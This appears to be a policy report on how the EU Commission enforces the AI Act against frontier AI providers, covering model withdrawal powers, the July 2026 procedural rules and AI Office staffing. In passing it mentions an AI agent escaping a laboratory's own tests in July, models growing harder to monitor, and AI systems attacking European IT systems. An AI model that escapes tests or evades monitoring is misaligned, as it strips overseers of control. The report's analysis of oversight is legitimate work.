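In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

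Answers to these questions could fill gaps in the Commission's legal case. Under the unnamed official's reading, the Commission needs to show an effect in the EU, which reports have established for Hugging Face but not for the three organisations in Anthropic's case. Information about what the companies have changed would help the Commission judge whether any failings continued after 2 August.

But the answers come from the companies themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the Future Society and two other civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results, for instance. The Commission could already do some of this by testing the models under Article 92, though testing today's model would not necessarily show what happened in a laboratory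 in July.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. Its unnamed sources said proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. But the Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So Euronews' October statement that the EU was "investigating" the companies was true only in the loose sense that officials were asking questions. If the Commission does open proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic will have a strong reason to invoke the testing exemption, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide what the exemption covers.

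## Readiness to restrict or withdraw a model: the will and the means

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, any request for measures under Article 93 or any fine. Mätzler's review of the first months of enforcement, published on 2 December, is about requests for information. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only such requests. Officials' statements are therefore the main evidence of whether the Commission would take a model off the market. Its ability to do so is easier to judge, because the procedural rules are public and the AI Office's staffing is partly known.

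### What officials have committed the Commission to

The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls dialogue the first tool of choice, has the most careful wording. It states that the AI Office "may use these powers in cases where technical compliance dialogues are ...". This commits the Commission to very little, because "may" leaves it free to do nothing and the same condition covers every power on the list, from requesting documents to recalling a model. A provider can infer that the Office would normally talk to it first, but not how serious a problem must be before the Office might restrict or withdraw its model.

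Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". This is narrower than Article 93, which sets no such threshold. Similarly, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) wrote of "serious cases" in its August summary, and Christoph wrote of "the most extreme case" in May. If the Commission asked a company to withdraw a model over missing paperwork, the company could quote Regnier to argue that the request was disproportionate, but a remark at a press briefing would not bind the Commission in court.

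Regnier's answer mattered mainly for its timing. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents. Cornelißen's headline calls this a threat, which fairly describes the tone, but Regnier did not say that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were extreme cases or that the Commission was considering a recall.

Henna Virkkunen told the Dublin summit on 14 October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. This went further than Regnier and the FAQ, which described the Commission's powers but not its willingness to use them. Virkkunen is also closer to the decision than a spokesperson or the Office's staff. But she did not mention withdrawal, and a fine or binding commitments could also make companies comply. Her more specific promises have been about information. In June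 she told the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August.

No official has said publicly what kind of harm would lead to a withdrawal. One argument for not publishing a threshold is that companies would learn how much harm they could cause without having a model withdrawn. But without one, a provider has little reason to think it is close to a withdrawal.

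Under the Act, a provider needs no approval before it releases a general-purpose model. It must assess and mitigate the risks itself, and the Commission can object afterwards. Some press coverage has made the EU's position sound stricter. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, from mid-September, was summarised as a demand that companies prove their compliance to operate in the region.

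### Von der Leyen's speech on pacing the frontier

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address on 16 September, five days after Regnier's remark. She spoke of convening the laboratories but not of compelling them. The official summary, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists a plan to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It also promises more work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners.

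According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), the phrase "pace the frontier" comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had used it four days earlier in an essay urging rival laboratories to slow down. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that the EU should think it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", apparently meaning AI that improves itself, because the heads of the most advanced companies thought so. She gave no date for the meeting and did not say which companies she would invite.

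Von der Leyen and Regnier were talking about different things, so her speech was not a retreat from his position. She wanted laboratories to develop new models more slowly, which the Act gives the Commission no power to order. Article 93 covers a model's availability on the market, and the exemption for research and testing puts most development before release outside the Commission's powers. She could do little more than issue an invitation. Still, the speech shows that the Commission wants Anthropic and its rivals as partners in one project while it questions them about their safety in another, and asking them to withdraw a model would make the partnership harder.

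### What a withdrawal would change

A withdrawal would end the supply of a model in the EU, but the provider could still train it, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. Article 93 concerns one model at a time, so a company asked to withdraw its newest model could still sell its older ones. News reports have tended to blur the difference between withdrawing a model and shutting out its provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to restrict access to the market, which is about right. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Brussels cutting off the companies' own access to the EU market.

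How much withdrawing a model would protect Europeans depends on the risk. Withdrawal works best against harm from Europeans' own use of the model, such as manipulation by a chatbot or failures in products built on it. It does much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker outside the EU could still use the model against a European target. It would do almost nothing about an agent that escapes from a laboratory's own tests, as happened in July, because the laboratory would keep the agent and the test environment. And if a provider has published a model's weights, copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

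For risks of those kinds, withdrawal is useful mainly as leverage, since a company that wants its European revenue back has a reason to fix its safety practices everywhere. But a provider might lose less money by refusing to withdraw a model than by complying. If it earns 20% of its worldwide turnover from selling one model in the EU, withdrawing the model for a year would cost it that 20%, while the maximum fine for refusing is 3%. Refusing would be cheaper unless the Commission could fine it repeatedly or customers left because of the dispute.

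Restriction is a more plausible first step than withdrawal. Cornelißen suggests it could mean that certain model versions or functions are unavailable in the EU. The Commission might, for instance, ask a provider to withhold a model's ability to act as an agent, or to offer a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted security firms. Most customers would keep the service, and the Commission could more easily defend the measure as proportionate.

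### The pressures for and against

The United States is the obvious obstacle, since most of the leading providers are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Bertuzzi in August that the US administration might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests". He said it had done so in December 2025, when the Commission sought to apply its rules on digital markets, and again in the summer, when the Commission sought to fine Google. McNamara's warning is a prediction based on these cases, and no specific American threat over the withdrawal of a model has come to light. The Commission also sometimes goes ahead anyway. McNeil reported on 31 July that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies within a week, and that such fines had irked President Trump.

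Withdrawing a model would be a bigger provocation than a fine, because it would stop an American company from selling its main product. It would also come while US officials are arguing that slowing down could give China an advantage (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

The political balance shifted a little in November. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that Trump is weaker now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress, but thought it would take time. A weaker president may find it harder to retaliate if the Commission restricts a model, but the Commission may not want a dispute over one model while it is looking for American partners for an agreement.

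Europe's dependence on these models is a less visible pressure against restricting them, and perhaps a stronger one. Von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw "the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from the previous year, when she had presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence. A strategy of getting value from models developed elsewhere suffers when one of them is withdrawn. European companies experienced this in June, when US export controls forced Anthropic to pull a model over concerns about its hacking abilities. Citing the episode, Cornelißen advises software teams to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk and to rehearse switching to another provider. If more companies did this, a withdrawal would do less harm and the Commission could more easily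 ask for one.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

Those who want strict enforcement do not all agree on what it should focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". Her warning is reasonable given how small the office is, but if the office never acts on the most visible cases, it will find it harder to persuade companies that it intends to act on the others.

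### The July 2026 rules on evaluations and interim measures

A regulator that wants to remove a model needs a procedure that can withstand a court challenge. The Commission adopted one on 20 July 2026, in its implementing regulation on evaluations and fining proceedings, after consulting on a draft in the spring. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for the legal certainty it would bring and made seven recommendations. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission kept the draft's most intrusive kinds of access, such as access to model weights, in the adopted text.

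Several rules seem designed to stop a provider from complying in form only. When the European Commission requests access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It may set minimum standards for the model's speed and capacity, to prevent a provider from giving evaluators a connection so slow that a serious test would take months. The provider must also remove any technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

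The interim measures are the closest the Commission has to an emergency brake. Apart from their doubtful legal basis, they have three practical weaknesses.

The regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures "before opening proceedings" but does not mention the period afterwards. On a literal reading, the Commission would lose the option once it opened a case. This could soon matter if the Commission opens the proceedings that Bloomberg reports it is preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic. A court might read the phrase more broadly, to mean only that the Commission need not wait for proceedings, but officials who feared an urgent danger would be wise to issue the order before opening a case.

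The Commission also seems to have no power to fine a provider specifically for ignoring an interim order. Article 101, which sets out the fines, covers measures requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim ones. A provider that ignored an order would still be breaking EU law, and the Commission could fine it for the underlying infringement.

The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim order and does not expressly give the provider a hearing beforehand. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an adverse decision, so a company kept off the market without one could also challenge the order on that ground.

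### How many people the AI Office has

The published staff figures look inconsistent, partly because they count different groups:

- In 2024, when the Commission set up the AI Office, it planned for 140 staff across all of the Office's work.
- In June 2026, Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Most of those in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.
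- On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people.
- On 31 July, McNeil reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would monitor AI companies.

The first two figures are consistent. The Office had reached its planned size by June, and a little under a third of its staff worked on AI safety. The July figure of 36 very likely refers to the same unit as Virkkunen's "over 40". The difference could come from departures or from counting only permanent staff, but neither source explains it.

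It is unclear whether the 38 are new staff. McNeil calls them additional, which would bring the whole Office to about 180. But the headline describes "a new team of 38", which is so close to the existing unit's 36 that the report may have presented that unit as a new one. If the 38 are new, some of them may also work on other things. Christoph noted in May that the Digital Omnibus, then still under negotiation, would make the Office responsible for supervising many AI systems as well as models. So the number of people working on systemic-risk models could be anywhere from 36 to nearly 80.

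The Commission wrote in its FAQ that the AI Office had "established the structures and competencies" it needed to use its powers. By Christoph's account, the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An AI Safety unit of 40 is a quarter of that target, although part of the Regulation and Compliance unit would also count towards it, because the target covers all supervision of such models, including copyright and documentation. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, which is a reason to treat its number as advocacy.

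The German MEP Axel Voss also doubts the Office's strength, but draws a different conclusion. Citing its "lack of capacities", he told Bertuzzi he hoped it would not waste energy on "niche concerns" and would align its priorities with those of the Commission's platform regulators. Christoph compares the Office unfavourably with those regulators, because they had more staff and years of experience in competition cases when they began.

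Headcount may matter less for a single withdrawal than these critics suggest. A handful of people can write the request. Most of the work is in justifying it, with an evaluation and a file that can withstand scrutiny from the provider's scientists and lawyers. A unit of 40 could probably do that once, but it would struggle to do it for two companies at the same time while also reading the answers from more than 30 others.

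### Outside experts and access to models

The Commission is trying to make up for its small size by using outside experts. Bertuzzi reports that it is turning to the Scientific Panel and a pool of specialised AI safety firms because public authorities are competing with the private sector for scarce talent.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. They alert the Office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, whom the European Commission also lists as a panel member. The list does not explain how the two roles relate.

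The July rules let the Commission appoint panel members directly as evaluators of a model, which makes the panel more useful for enforcement than its advisory title suggests. To appoint other experts, the Commission must use public procurement or hold an open call, from which it can keep a standing list. In each case it must consider the expert's independence, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, since the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models often got it by working for the companies that build them. The rules do not automatically disqualify such firms, but the provider may object to an appointment, and the Commission may end it if the provider clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

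The EU already has some access to the latest models through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model by June, according to Pisonero Hernández. By 10 September, Cornelißen writes, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the most concrete sign that EU bodies can examine frontier models. But the Commission has not described the tests as an Article 92 evaluation, and a company can presumably withdraw access it has offered. ENISA's expertise also covers only one of the systemic risks. Its results could help the Commission decide whether to open an evaluation of a model's hacking abilities, but they would be of little use in assessing risks from biological weapons or manipulation.

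Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because a laboratory has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels it to disclose these choices as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without requiring providers to make particular ones.

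The gap is probably narrower than this suggests, at least for companies that signed the Code of Practice, because they must already explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But if a provider has explained its reasoning and the Commission's evaluators would accept less risk, the Commission still has to persuade a court that its limit is the right one in order to defend a withdrawal. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies that limit.
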